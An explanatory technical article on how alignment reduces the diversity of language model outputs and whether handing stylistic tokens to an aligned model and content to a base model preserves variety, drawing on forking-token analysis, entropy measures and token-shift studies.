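# Forking tokens and semantic diversity when an aligned model writes the stylistic tokens of a base model's text

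## Base models, aligned models and a text written by both

In base-aligned collaboration, two versions of the same language model write one response together. The base model has learned only to predict the next token of general text, while the aligned model has had further training on instructions or human preferences. When asked the same open-ended question many times, the base model gives varied answers of uneven quality, and the aligned model gives good answers that are similar to one another. Researchers who combine the two hope to get answers that are both varied and good.

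Some of these methods take openings, formatting and connecting words from the aligned model and much of the content from the base model. This division may not work if openings and connecting words also determine what a text is about, because the text may then return to the aligned model's most common subjects even when the base model writes every noun.

### Tokens, sampling and entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Given a prompt and the text written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. A decoding program picks one token from it, adds the token to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

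P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token, once written, becomes part of the condition for all the later ones, and an ordinary decoder never goes back to revise it.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it returns the same response every time. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to its probability. Two settings, temperature and top-p, control the draw. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. Top-p sampling cuts off the improbable tail. At p = 0.9, the decoder draws only from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

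Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is log 4, about 1.39, and its exponential is 4, the effective number of choices. If one token has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy drops to about 0.17 and the effective number to about 1.2. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would keep all four tokens in the first case but only the most likely one in the second, so the other three would never appear.

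High entropy at a single position does not guarantee variety of subject. When both options are equally likely, a choice between "big" and "large" has the same entropy as one between "ship" and "dog", but only the second changes the story.

### What alignment does to repeated samples

A base model does not reliably follow instructions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that it tends instead to repeat the question, invent further questions, add background to the question, or answer in a form that people dislike. Alignment training corrects this. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good answers. Preference training often follows and raises the probability of the kind of response that raters prefer.

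*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that compared repeated responses to the same prompt from Meta's base model Llama-3-8B and its aligned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model answered each prompt ten times. The prompts were open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A classifier grouped the responses into clusters of equivalent meaning, and a reward model, which predicts human ratings, scored each response. The base model averaged 8.13 clusters per prompt and a reward of 1.28, while the aligned model averaged 2.58 clusters and a reward of 7.62. The paper describes this as 3.15 times the diversity for the base model and 5.95 times the quality for the aligned model. The diversity ratio compares counts, but a reward score has no natural zero, so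 the quality ratio should not be taken literally as "six times better".

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar drop for another pair of models, the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B. Both answered 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Ten responses per question formed an average of 9.26 clusters for the base model and 3.58 for the aligned model. All ten responses fell into one cluster on 28.5% of questions for the aligned model and 1% for the base model. The clusters are based on shared word pairs, so paraphrases of the same answer can fall into different clusters, and the counts reflect wording as well as meaning.

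A mode is an answer or subject that appears in a large share of a model's samples. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. Rarer responses compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier, among other images. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's samples on a few such modes. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a fall in next-token entropy, since alignment moves probability onto fewer tokens and the samples become more similar.

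Researchers dispute how far this goes across ordinary prompts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between two responses from the same model was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Schaeffer and colleagues object that responses to one prompt score high even when their ideas differ. In their re-analysis, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed 0.8. Nobody has yet collected a matched set of human answers, and people also use common metaphors such as "time is a river". Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny the concentration, however, and the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as their different-idea pairs.

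Some of the diversity that models lose in post-training is diversity among wrong answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks Olmo 3 7B, a model whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage of training. On tasks with checkable answers, the paper measures diversity among all responses and then among only the correct ones. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38% of the loss remained among correct answers, so most of the lost diversity was in the errors. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys formatting instructions, 83.4% remained. Creative writing has no wrong answers to remove. On that task, the base model's 16 samples per prompt amounted to 6.9 effective modes and the aligned models' to about 2.6, while a language model judge preferred the aligned stories to the base model's more than 97% of the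 time.

The loss of diversity also isn't confined to one stage of training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that responses were already strikingly similar after supervised fine-tuning and became only modestly more similar afterwards. Karouzos and colleagues found that the timing varied with the training data. A version of Olmo 3 that learned from the reasoning of two teacher models lost 62% of its semantic diversity at fine-tuning, while a version with broader data lost 38% there and another 23% at the next stage, preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models on some datasets produce more variety than the target text contains, so collapse is not guaranteed.

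### Handing a text back and forth

Letting both models write the same text might combine the base model's variety with the aligned model's quality. In a handoff, one model writes some of the tokens and the other writes the rest. A rule called a router decides which model writes next. It may depend on how uncertain the base model is, on whether the next token is punctuation or a function word, or on both. Wang and colleagues call their version BACo. The aligned model writes the first token. After each word, the router picks a model, which samples the next word from its own distribution. The text can end only where the aligned model's top-ranked token is the end marker. The lay summary of *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* on the conference's website says that the aligned ("polished") model provides fluency and accuracy, while the base ("raw") model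 writes wherever the text could go several ways.

Put simply, the hope is that form comes from the aligned model and subject from the base model. The form lies in the stylistic tokens: opening phrases, discourse markers, hedges, punctuation marks, line breaks. But the two models do not write separate layers of a text. Each reads everything that the other has written and continues from there. Take the simplest case, in which the aligned model writes the opening o and the base model writes all the rest. The probability that the text ends up on subject s is then

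P(s) = Σₒ P_aligned(o) × P_base(s | o)

The base model chooses the subject of each text, but its choice depends on the opening, and the aligned model determines how often each opening appears. As an invented example, suppose there are two possible openings, and the base model picks a certain subject 10% of the time after the neutral one and 90% of the time after the chatty one. On its own, the base model writes the chatty opening in 5% of its samples, so the subject appears in 14% of them. If the aligned model writes the chatty opening 95% of the time, the subject appears in 86% of the mixed texts.

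The combined text is more likely to keep the base model's semantic diversity if the aligned model's usual openings don't limit what can follow. Wang and colleagues give the first token to the aligned model because early tokens have an outsized influence on the rest, and because a good start makes a degenerate text less likely. The same influence means that the first words may also narrow the text's content.

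### One story prompt

Wang and colleagues print six outputs for the prompt "Tell me a story in five sentences about a girl and her dog", ranging from text written entirely by the base model to text written entirely by the aligned model. All six start with "Here is a story about a girl and her dog". That phrase is purely stylistic, since it repeats the request and rules out almost nothing. The stories that follow differ. In one, Mary and Spot play with a ball in the park. In another, Sarah sits on a porch with a rescued retriever called Max. In a third, Lily and her retriever, also called Max, find a clearing full of wildflowers.

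In the three outputs with the most base-model writing, the next words are "Once upon a time". This is also a stock phrase with hardly any content of its own, but it narrows the subject, which the earlier phrase left open. It makes a nursery tale likely, and it makes a story told by the dog or set in a police kennel unlikely. All three outputs continue with a girl named Mary and a dog named Spot.

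The example illustrates the distinction but doesn't prove anything about the handoff. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding here, with one output per setting, and "Once upon a time" appears even when the base model writes alone. Lily and Max, who are in the story the aligned model wrote alone, also appear in one of the mixed texts, but the aligned model wrote more of the words at that setting and may have written the names too.

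### The worry as a chain of claims

The case against a stylistic handoff consists of four claims:

1. Alignment shifts stylistic tokens most.
2. Some of these tokens decide the subject of the text.
3. The aligned model's choice at those tokens leads to the aligned model's own modes.
4. The base model, writing on from that point, follows.

The worry needs all four, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

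The main evidence for the claim about style comes from Lin and colleagues, who compared base and aligned models on the same texts and found that the two usually rank the same token first. The disagreements are concentrated near the start of a response and in words such as "However", "Here" and "Thank". Wang and colleagues build on this finding, since a base model that already has the content needs help only with the form. But the finding also raises the worry that text written by both models will stay narrow. If alignment narrowed the range of subjects through the choice of nouns, letting the base model write the nouns would undo the narrowing. If it works through the stylistic tokens instead, the narrowing would remain, because the aligned model still writes those tokens.

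A shift in style reduces variety only if the shifted tokens are also forking tokens, meaning tokens that change the outcome of the text when replaced by another likely token. Detecting a forking token requires sampling repeated continuations from each alternative. A large difference between two models' probabilities isn't enough, because the probabilities of "Certainly" and "Sure" may differ greatly between the models even when both words lead to the same spread of stories.

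Fortier and colleagues come close to testing the last two claims together. They had three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters complete the line "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" 100 times each. The comparisons were fairly varied, from rubber bands to worms, with some clustering. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same line, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of its completions. The added words have nothing to do with time or rivers, and the base model wrote everything after the prompt.

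After the chatty opening, the base models chose from a narrow range, but not always the aligned model's range. When the topic was language, Llama 3.1 8B most often chose a bridge, whereas the same model most often chose a map after Fortier and colleagues had fine-tuned it on a small set of instructions. An opening can therefore reduce variety without leading the base model to the aligned model's most common choices. The experiment is also narrow, because the researchers wrote the opening themselves and the next word or two after "time is" determine the whole subject. A base model writing a story has many more chances to take a different direction.

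## What a forking token is and how one is found

A researcher can find out which words determine what a text is about by changing one token at a time and seeing how the text then continues. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure called Forking Paths Analysis.

A token counts as a fork only if a probable alternative would change the outcome. The alternative has to be probable because almost any text changes direction after a sufficiently odd word. "Billy woke up in a coconut" would start a strange story, but a model would hardly ever write it. "Billy woke up in a hotel" and "Billy woke up in a spaceship" are both plausible, and they unsurprisingly lead to different stories. It would be more surprising if "Billy woke up in a" led to a summer holiday and "Billy woke up in the" led to science fiction. A fork like that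 would be a problem for a stylistic handoff, because a router that gives function words to the aligned model would also let that model choose between the two stories.

### Resampling a text at every token

The analysis has four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt once, by greedy decoding. Bigelow and colleagues call this answer the base path, a name that has nothing to do with base models.
2. At each position in the base path, a program lists the most probable next tokens. It keeps at most ten and drops any with a probability below 5%.
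3. The program adds each listed token to the part of the base path that comes before it, and the model writes 30 continuations from there.
4. A second language model reads each finished text and extracts its outcome, such as the final answer to a question.

The function R turns an outcome into a list of numbers, with a 1 for the answer that the text reached and a 0 for every other answer. Averaging these lists gives the outcome distributions. If token w stands at position t, the distribution is

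o_{t,w} = Σ_s P(continuation s | base path before t, then w) × R(s)

Before the model has picked a token at position t, it is the average over the possible tokens:

o_t = Σ_w P(w | base path before t) × o_{t,w}

The first sum is exact if it runs over every possible continuation. With 30 sampled continuations, counting the outcomes gives an estimate, because likely continuations already appear more often in the sample. Bigelow and colleagues describe also weighting each sample by its probability, but with ordinary samples this would count likelihood twice and let a few continuations dominate the result.

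In an invented example, "a" has a probability of 0.7 after "Billy woke up in" and "the" has 0.3. Holiday stories make up 80% of the continuations after "a" and 10% of those after "the". Before the choice, the share of holiday stories is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. Once the base path contains "a", the share rises to 80%.

### Sudden changes along the base path

When the base path goes through a fork, the outcome distribution o_t jumps from one position to the next. To detect such jumps, Bigelow and colleagues first reduce the distribution at each position to a single number, y_t = d(o_0, o_t), which is its distance from the distribution at the start of the text. They use L2 distance for d, the square root of the summed squared differences.

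A change-point model then cuts the series into segments and fits a straight line to each one:

y_t = β_i × t + δ_i, for positions t in segment i

The slope β_i allows for gradual drift within a segment, and a break between two segments marks a sudden change. The model is Bayesian, so it samples many ways of dividing the series into segments and estimates the probability of a change at each position. Bigelow and colleagues count a text as having a change point if at least one change is more than nine times as probable as no change.

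The single number y_t can miss a switch from one answer to another. Suppose a text starts with its probability spread evenly over three answers, then becomes certain of A, then switches to certainty of B. Both certainties are equally far from the starting point, so y_t stays the same when the answer switches. The software also tended to find false changes in nearly flat series, where it magnified tiny fluctuations. The researchers tuned a noise setting by hand and added a little random noise to the series to suppress them.

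### Forks that the base path passed by

The change-point model follows only the tokens that the base path contains. An alternative that the model might have sampled, but didn't, leaves no lasting trace in o_t. Bigelow and colleagues therefore run a second test, a survival analysis, which asks how likely the text is to get through without picking a token that would change the outcome. At each position they add up the probabilities of the alternatives that lead somewhere very different from the base path's own token w*:

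h(t) = Σ_w P(w | base path before t) × 1[d(o_{t,w}, o_{t,w*}) > ε]

The bracket is 1 if the distance exceeds the threshold ε and 0 otherwise. The main results use ε = 0.6. With only two possible outcomes, a distance of 0.6 corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points.

The paper gives the survival probability as S(t) = 1 − ∏h(t′), where the product runs over all positions up to t. The standard form is S(t) = ∏(1 − h(t′)). If the hazard h is 0.02 at each of 100 positions, the standard form gives a survival probability of 13%, while the printed form gives practically 100%. The survival curves in the paper fall as the text gets longer, as they would under the standard form, so the mistake is probably only in the printed equation.

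A low survival value doesn't mean that a fresh sample is likely to end differently, because the calculation assumes that the text returns to the base path after every harmless substitution. A real sample leaves the base path at the first different word and may have other forks after that, or none.

### Forks in GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to an instruction-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Sampling for one base path took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars, so they used only 30 prompts for most tasks.

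| Task | What the model had to do | Texts with a change point | Mean survival at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
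| HotpotQA | Combine several facts to answer a question | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two supplied endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The two tests can differ widely. In CoinFlip, no text had a change point, since the model was sure of its answer from the first word, but mean survival was only 0.20 because many small chances of going wrong added up. Across all the tasks, the number of change points in a text had practically no correlation with its survival.

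Many of the changes in LastLetter, MMLU and AQuA came near the end of the text, and some of these forks are trivial. In one physics question, the distribution of final answers did not settle until the model wrote "a = 9.8". The digit 9 had a probability of 54% and the digit 8 had 29%, and choosing the digit was nearly the same as choosing the answer. In HotpotQA and GSM8K, most changes fell in the middle, often at a step in the reasoning. In one HotpotQA example, the model had to identify an actress by her date of birth. Up to the 34th token, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia", and almost all the continuations ended with Mia Sara.

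Forks at digits and names pose little risk to a stylistic handoff, because the base model could still write those tokens. Forks at tokens with no apparent content are more worrying. In one GSM8K problem, the text had reached the words "weekly consumption". If an opening parenthesis came next, the most common final answer was $3,528, and if "by" came next, it was $504. The parenthesis only introduced a detail that the solution didn't need. In another example, the outcome depended on the choice between "that" and "who". These examples show that such forks exist but not how common they are, because Bigelow and colleagues don't count how many forks fall on punctuation or function words.

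### Why the story result says little about subjects

If stories rarely have a sudden fork, an aligned model's connecting words might do little harm. StoryCloze, the only creative task in the set, is weak evidence that they rarely do, because its 7% is about two of 30 stories and the prompt left the model very little freedom. The prompt supplied the first sentence and required exactly five sentences, the last of which had to be one of two given sentences, word for word. The outcome was which of the two endings appeared.

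A story about a hotel and a story about a spaceship would count as the same outcome if they ended with the same sentence. The supplied first sentence had also determined much of the subject before the analysis began. The 7% therefore describes how often the choice between two endings changed abruptly, not how often a model that is free to choose its subject commits to one.

Individual words could still influence the choice of ending, despite the low figure. The outcome distribution often drifted from one ending towards the other, more so than in any other task, and the change-point model does not count gradual drift as a fork. Mean survival was 0.27, similar to the reasoning tasks, so the stories contained alternatives that would have led to the other ending.

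Whether a token is a fork also depends on what R records. For a free story, R could record the subject, the setting or the fate of the main character, and each choice would produce a different set of forks. For tasks without a fixed set of answers, Bigelow and colleagues suggest using an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, but they didn't try it. They also used an aligned model, so their results can't show where a base model's texts fork.

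### A cheaper estimate

Cost was one reason for the small number of prompts. The results are also noisy, with only 30 samples per token. If half of all continuations end in a certain answer, an estimate from 30 of them will typically be off by about nine percentage points, so a plot of such estimates looks jagged even if the true share stays the same from token to token.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of the jaggedness is noise. They analyzed 100 MMLU questions with 200 samples per branch and two questions with 1,000 samples per branch, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. They resampled once per sentence for the reasoning model because its texts are much longer. The dataset totaled 1.77 billion tokens.

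With this many samples, the curves became smooth except for a few sharp jumps. The remaining error also shrank as expected from random sampling alone. Such error falls in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of samples, so a log-log plot of error against S should have a slope of −0.5. On the two questions with the most samples, the measured slope was −0.49.

Since neighbouring positions usually have almost the same outcome distribution, they can share their samples. *Forking Fast* describes a statistical model that does this in three stages:

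1. A change-point algorithm called PELT divides the text into segments at the apparent forks.
2. Within each segment, the model pools the answer counts from nearby positions and gives the closest ones the most weight. The pooled counts set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of proportions.
3. Cross-validation sets the details, such as how readily PELT adds a break and how widely the pooling reaches. The program fits the model to four fifths of the samples and keeps the settings that best predict the rest.

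Pooling never crosses a segment boundary, so it doesn't blur a jump into a gentle slope.

Smoothing helps most when there are few samples. When the analysis covered every token, smoothing made five samples as accurate as about 110 unsmoothed ones and 30 as accurate as about 220. At 100 samples, it helped by a factor of only 1.6. Researchers can also reduce sampling by skipping positions. Taking 15 samples at every fourth token requires an eighth as many samples as taking 30 at every token, and the paper reports only a small rise in error for a reduction of this size.

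For finding forks, the error close to a fork matters more than the average error, and the method does worse there. It improved the estimates around moderate forks, where the outcome distribution shifted by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had no advantage at a threshold of 0.15, and at 0.20 the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Checking only widely spaced tokens is also risky, because an analysis that looked at every sixteenth token mostly missed the forks.

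The new results support the earlier claim that a few tokens change the outcome sharply. But much of the small movement between these forks looks like sampling noise, so a model's likely answer seems steadier than it did to Bigelow and colleagues, who called it "considerably more chaotic" than the confident final answers suggest. The new study didn't reanalyse the GPT-3.5 texts, so it's unknown which of the old change points would still appear with more sampling. It also covers only multiple-choice questions and two models of the same size. According to the paper, an AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The main text and appendix give slightly different slopes for the larger dataset. The central result, that independent samples have independent sampling error, is what statistical theory would predict.

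### Entropy, disagreement and influence

Even the cheaper analysis needs many continuations, so researchers often look for forks with quicker measures. One is the entropy of the next-token distribution. Another is disagreement, where two models prefer different tokens at the same position. Neither is the same as influence on the outcome, and each of the three can occur without the others, as these invented numbers show:

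| Two possible tokens | Probabilities in model 1 | Probabilities in model 2 | Texts that reach outcome A after each token | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| company / company's | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 20% / 20% | High entropy |
| let's / let us | 95% / 5% | 5% / 95% | 20% / 20% | Disagreement |
| a / the | 94% / 6% | 94% / 6% | 20% / 90% | Influence |

People often equate forks with high entropy, largely because of *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025). They had the model Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. Over half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672, which is about the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. Words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose" had the highest average entropy, while word endings and fragments of code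 or formulas had the lowest.

Wang, Yu and colleagues call the top 20% "forking tokens" and support the name with two experiments. In the first, they changed the sampling temperature only at positions above the threshold or only at those below it. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions hurt the model's scores more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy positions worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense. In the second, they trained models by reinforcement learning, updating them only on the high-entropy tokens. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised the 32-billion-parameter model's scores on two years of AIME problems by 7.7 and 11.0 points, while the 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way.

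Both experiments show that high-entropy tokens matter as a group. Neither replaced individual tokens to see how the answers changed, so many tokens in the group may affect only the wording. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this possibility. It found that most of the tokens used to plan a solution had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning.

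*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) tested individual tokens by resampling. The models had to decide whether two figures in company reports referred to the same fact. In each response, they took the five positions with the highest entropy, tried three alternative tokens at each, and sampled ten continuations per alternative. A position counted as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half the continuations changed the final answer. The test excludes cases such as "company" versus "company's", where the model is uncertain about a word but the answer stays the same.

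Some connecting words passed this stricter test. In models trained on the task with reinforcement learning alone, common forks included "but", "because" and "if". In models first trained on human explanations, forks were more often words such as "different", "not" and "annual". So even for the same task, the words that act as forks depend partly on how a model was trained. The method examines only high-entropy positions, so it can't find forks elsewhere.

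Entropy can also mislead because it mixes a choice of style with a choice of content. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the two. They divide the vocabulary into a list of connectives and formatting tokens on one side and everything else on the other. If s is the total probability of the tokens on the list, the entropy splits exactly:

H = H(s) + s × H_style + (1 − s) × H_content

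Here H(s) is the uncertainty about whether the next token is from the list, H_style is the uncertainty about which listed token it is, and H_content is the uncertainty among the remaining tokens. In a constructed example, the content entropy is 0.08 at one position and 1.34 at another, but the total entropy is higher at the first because it is uncertain whether a connective comes next and which one.

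The split doesn't prove that connectives are harmless, because some evidently affect what comes next. Papamichalis and Ruane also measured how much information the chosen connective gives about the next content token. In one reasoning model, it was 0.81 nats, compared with 0.69 nats of entropy in a fair coin flip. But they measured only the next content token, and a different next word may still lead to the same answer.

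Disagreement between models is an equally rough guide. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a small and a large reasoning model on the same 7.6 million tokens of text. The two models predicted different tokens at 10.8% of positions. At each of these, the large model continued from both tokens to the end of the sentence, and a third model judged whether the meaning, logic or conclusion had changed. It found a change at 4.9% of all positions, a little under half of the disagreements. The other differences were neutral, such as "let's" versus "let us". Entropy was still a useful hint, since the small model's average entropy was 3.8 times as high at the positions that changed the sentence as at all others. But a change within a sentence need not affect the final answer, and neither of the compared models was a base model.

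Influence is harder to observe where entropy is low. Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and its chance of being a change point, and many of the clearest change points fell on tokens to which GPT-3.5 had assigned high probability. But the formula for o_t limits how much a likely token can change the outcome. If a token has a probability of 94%, the outcome distribution before it is already almost the same as the one after it, so writing the token can't move any outcome by more than six percentage points. A large jump at a nearly certain token must therefore be noise or belong to a nearby fork. An unlikely alternative at the same position can still have a large effect. In the last row of the table, writing "the" instead of "a" raises the share of outcome A from 20% to 90%, although the entropy there is only 0.23.

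Such a token hardly affects the variety of a base model's own texts, because the base model seldom writes the alternative. It can matter a great deal in a handoff, if the aligned model prefers that alternative. If the aligned model takes over from the base model for the token at position t alone, the outcome distribution changes by

Σ_w [P_aligned(w) − P_base(w)] × o_{t,w}

where the base model writes the continuations for o_{t,w}. The sum is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and also if every token leads to the same outcomes. In each row of the table, one of these conditions holds, so a handoff would change nothing. But if the aligned model reversed the odds in the last row and wrote "the" 94% of the time, the share of texts with outcome A would rise from 24% to 86%.

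Forking Paths Analysis ignores alternative tokens with a probability below 5%, and the base model may well give a lower probability than that to an aligned model's most likely opening. A test of a handoff would therefore have to add the aligned model's most likely tokens to the alternatives and have the base model continue from each of them.

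## The case that alignment changes style and leaves the subject open

If alignment changed only the style of a model's answers, an aligned model could write the stylistic tokens of a base model's text without affecting its subject. The main evidence that alignment changes only style comes from Lin and colleagues, who checked how highly base models ranked each token their aligned versions had written.

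### How far each token has shifted

The comparison has three steps:

1. The aligned model answers a prompt by greedy decoding.
2. At each position, the base model reads the prompt and the aligned model's answer up to that point, and computes its own next-token distribution.
3. A program sorts all tokens by the base model's probabilities and records the rank η of the token that the aligned model wrote.

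A position is unshifted if η = 1, which means that both models rank the same token first. It is marginal if η is 2 or 3, and shifted if η is greater than 3. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each:

| Base model | Aligned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
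| Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

In a 300-token answer from Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 67 tokens would differ from the base model's top choice, and about 23 of those would be outside its top three.

The token that ends a text comes first in all three lists of frequently shifted tokens, so one of the main things the aligned models learned was when to stop. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the next tokens include "Thank", "Hello", "Great", "glad" and the first parts of "apologize" and "Remember". The other two lists include "Sure", "Here", "To", "However" and "cannot". Some of these tokens determine the format of what follows, as when "Here" leads to "Here are some", which it often does, or "1" starts a numbered list.

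Factual words were mostly at unshifted positions. When Lin and colleagues asked which dog breed is smallest, the base model also ranked the tokens of "Chihuahua" first, along with most of the details about the dog's size. The base model could also answer fluently on its own if its text started with "Thank you for asking! The".

The shift gets smaller as the answer goes on. The average rank of the aligned model's token falls below 5 soon after the fifth token, and the probability the base model gives this token keeps rising until it nears 1 toward the end. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, also falls.

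### From small shifts to a stylistic handoff

Lin and colleagues see these results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after turning a 65-billion-parameter base model into a good assistant with only about 1,000 training examples. According to the hypothesis, a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment teaches it which of its many formats to use when responding to users.

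If alignment mainly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the right format should be enough to get good answers from a base model. Lin and colleagues tested this with a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three assistant-style sample answers. OpenAI's models rated the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and accuracy. With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its aligned version. Llama-2-7B rose from 2.90 with a plain template to 4.33 with URIAL, just below the 4.47 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The sample answers are about renewable energy, police interrogation and a friend who stole money, so they can't have supplied the content for most of the 1,000 prompts.

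This suggests that in a handoff, the aligned model needs to write only the greetings, connecting words, list markers and endings, because the base model already has the content. Supporters of the handoff can argue that the two models give content words the same probabilities, and that different stylistic words lead to the same outcomes. If both claims hold, the mixed text would keep the base model's full range of subjects.

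Taken literally, however, this argument proves too much. If both points held everywhere, the aligned model's own texts would be as varied as the base model's, but the pilot by Wang and colleagues found far less variety in them. There are several ways to explain the difference:

- The missing variety may be mostly poor answers, or good answers that the aligned model combines into one longer response.
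- Alignment may have concentrated the probabilities at content words without changing which word comes first.
- Some of the stylistic tokens may affect the subject after all.

A handoff could work well under the first two explanations, but not if the third accounts for most of the loss.

### Variety inside a single answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue for the first explanation. They sampled five answers per question from Llama-2-7B, from its Chat version, and from the base model with the URIAL prompt. One set of questions covered 434 disputed topics. The other had 50 open-ended questions, such as how to improve one's time management, and many of these came from online forums.

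The aligned model's answers were more alike than the base model's. On the disputed questions, the average word overlap between two answers was 0.36 for the aligned model and 0.17 for the base model, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the open-ended questions, the averages were 0.34 and 0.11. But the aligned answers were also much longer, averaging 412 words on the disputed questions, compared with 37 for the base model.

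Lake and colleagues then had GPT-4 rate how much of the information in each base model answer also appeared in the aligned model's answer. When a base model answer contained information that the aligned answer lacked, it tended to be unhelpful. On the disputed questions, the base model usually argued for yes or no, while most aligned answers presented both sides. The aligned model therefore seems to put into one answer much of what the base model spreads over several. The tokens that Lin and colleagues found would help produce such answers, since "Here are some" and "1" both introduce lists.

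This is good evidence that alignment needn't remove useful information from answers to questions. The evidence doesn't apply to stories or metaphors, because one story about a girl and her dog can't also contain the four others the base model would have written, and one metaphor for time can't contain the alternatives. Karouzos and colleagues found a large drop in variety on creative writing, which neither bundling nor the removal of wrong answers can easily explain.

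The URIAL results also show that some similarity comes with the style. The prompt raised the average word overlap between the base model's answers to 0.23 on the disputed questions and 0.24 on the open-ended ones, about a third of the way to the aligned model's overlap on the first set and over half on the second. Some of this increase may come from length, since the URIAL answers were longer than the plain ones and longer answers have more common words to share. Word overlap also doesn't measure whether the answers became more alike in meaning.

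### The same top token with a different spread

The second explanation is possible because η records only a rank. Suppose a story begins "Once there was a" and eight animals could come next. Both models rank "dragon" first, but the aligned model gives it a probability of 95% and the base model 30%. In each model, the other seven share the rest equally.

| | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
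| Probability of "dragon" | 95% | 30% |
| Probability of each other animal | 0.7% | 10% |
| Rank of "dragon" | 1 | 1 |
| Effective number of choices | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Chance that two stories have the same animal | 90% | 16% |
| Average number of different animals in ten stories | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Lin and colleagues would count this position as unshifted, although the aligned model has lost most of the variety there. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the aligned model would write only about dragons, while the base model would still choose among seven animals. A text can therefore have a high share of unshifted positions even if alignment has greatly reduced the range of subjects.

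The rank can also exaggerate a difference. If the aligned model's most likely word were "horse" instead, the position could count as shifted even though the base model would write about a horse in one story out of ten. This is because "horse" is tied with six other animals in the base model's ranking and might come as low as eighth.

The other measurements by Lin and colleagues partly fill this gap. Near the end of a response, the base model gives the aligned model's token a probability close to 1, so the base model's distribution has little spread to lose. Earlier in the response, that probability is lower on average, which leaves more room for the kind of difference in the table.

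This weakens the claim that alignment leaves content words alone, but it strengthens the case for a handoff. If the base model writes the animal, the share of dragons falls from 95% to 30%, and the other animals come back. For the handoff to be useful, the two models must have different distributions over content words, because otherwise the base model would have no extra variety to add. The words before "Once there was a" must also leave the base model's distribution wide.

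### Agreement on a text that the aligned model started

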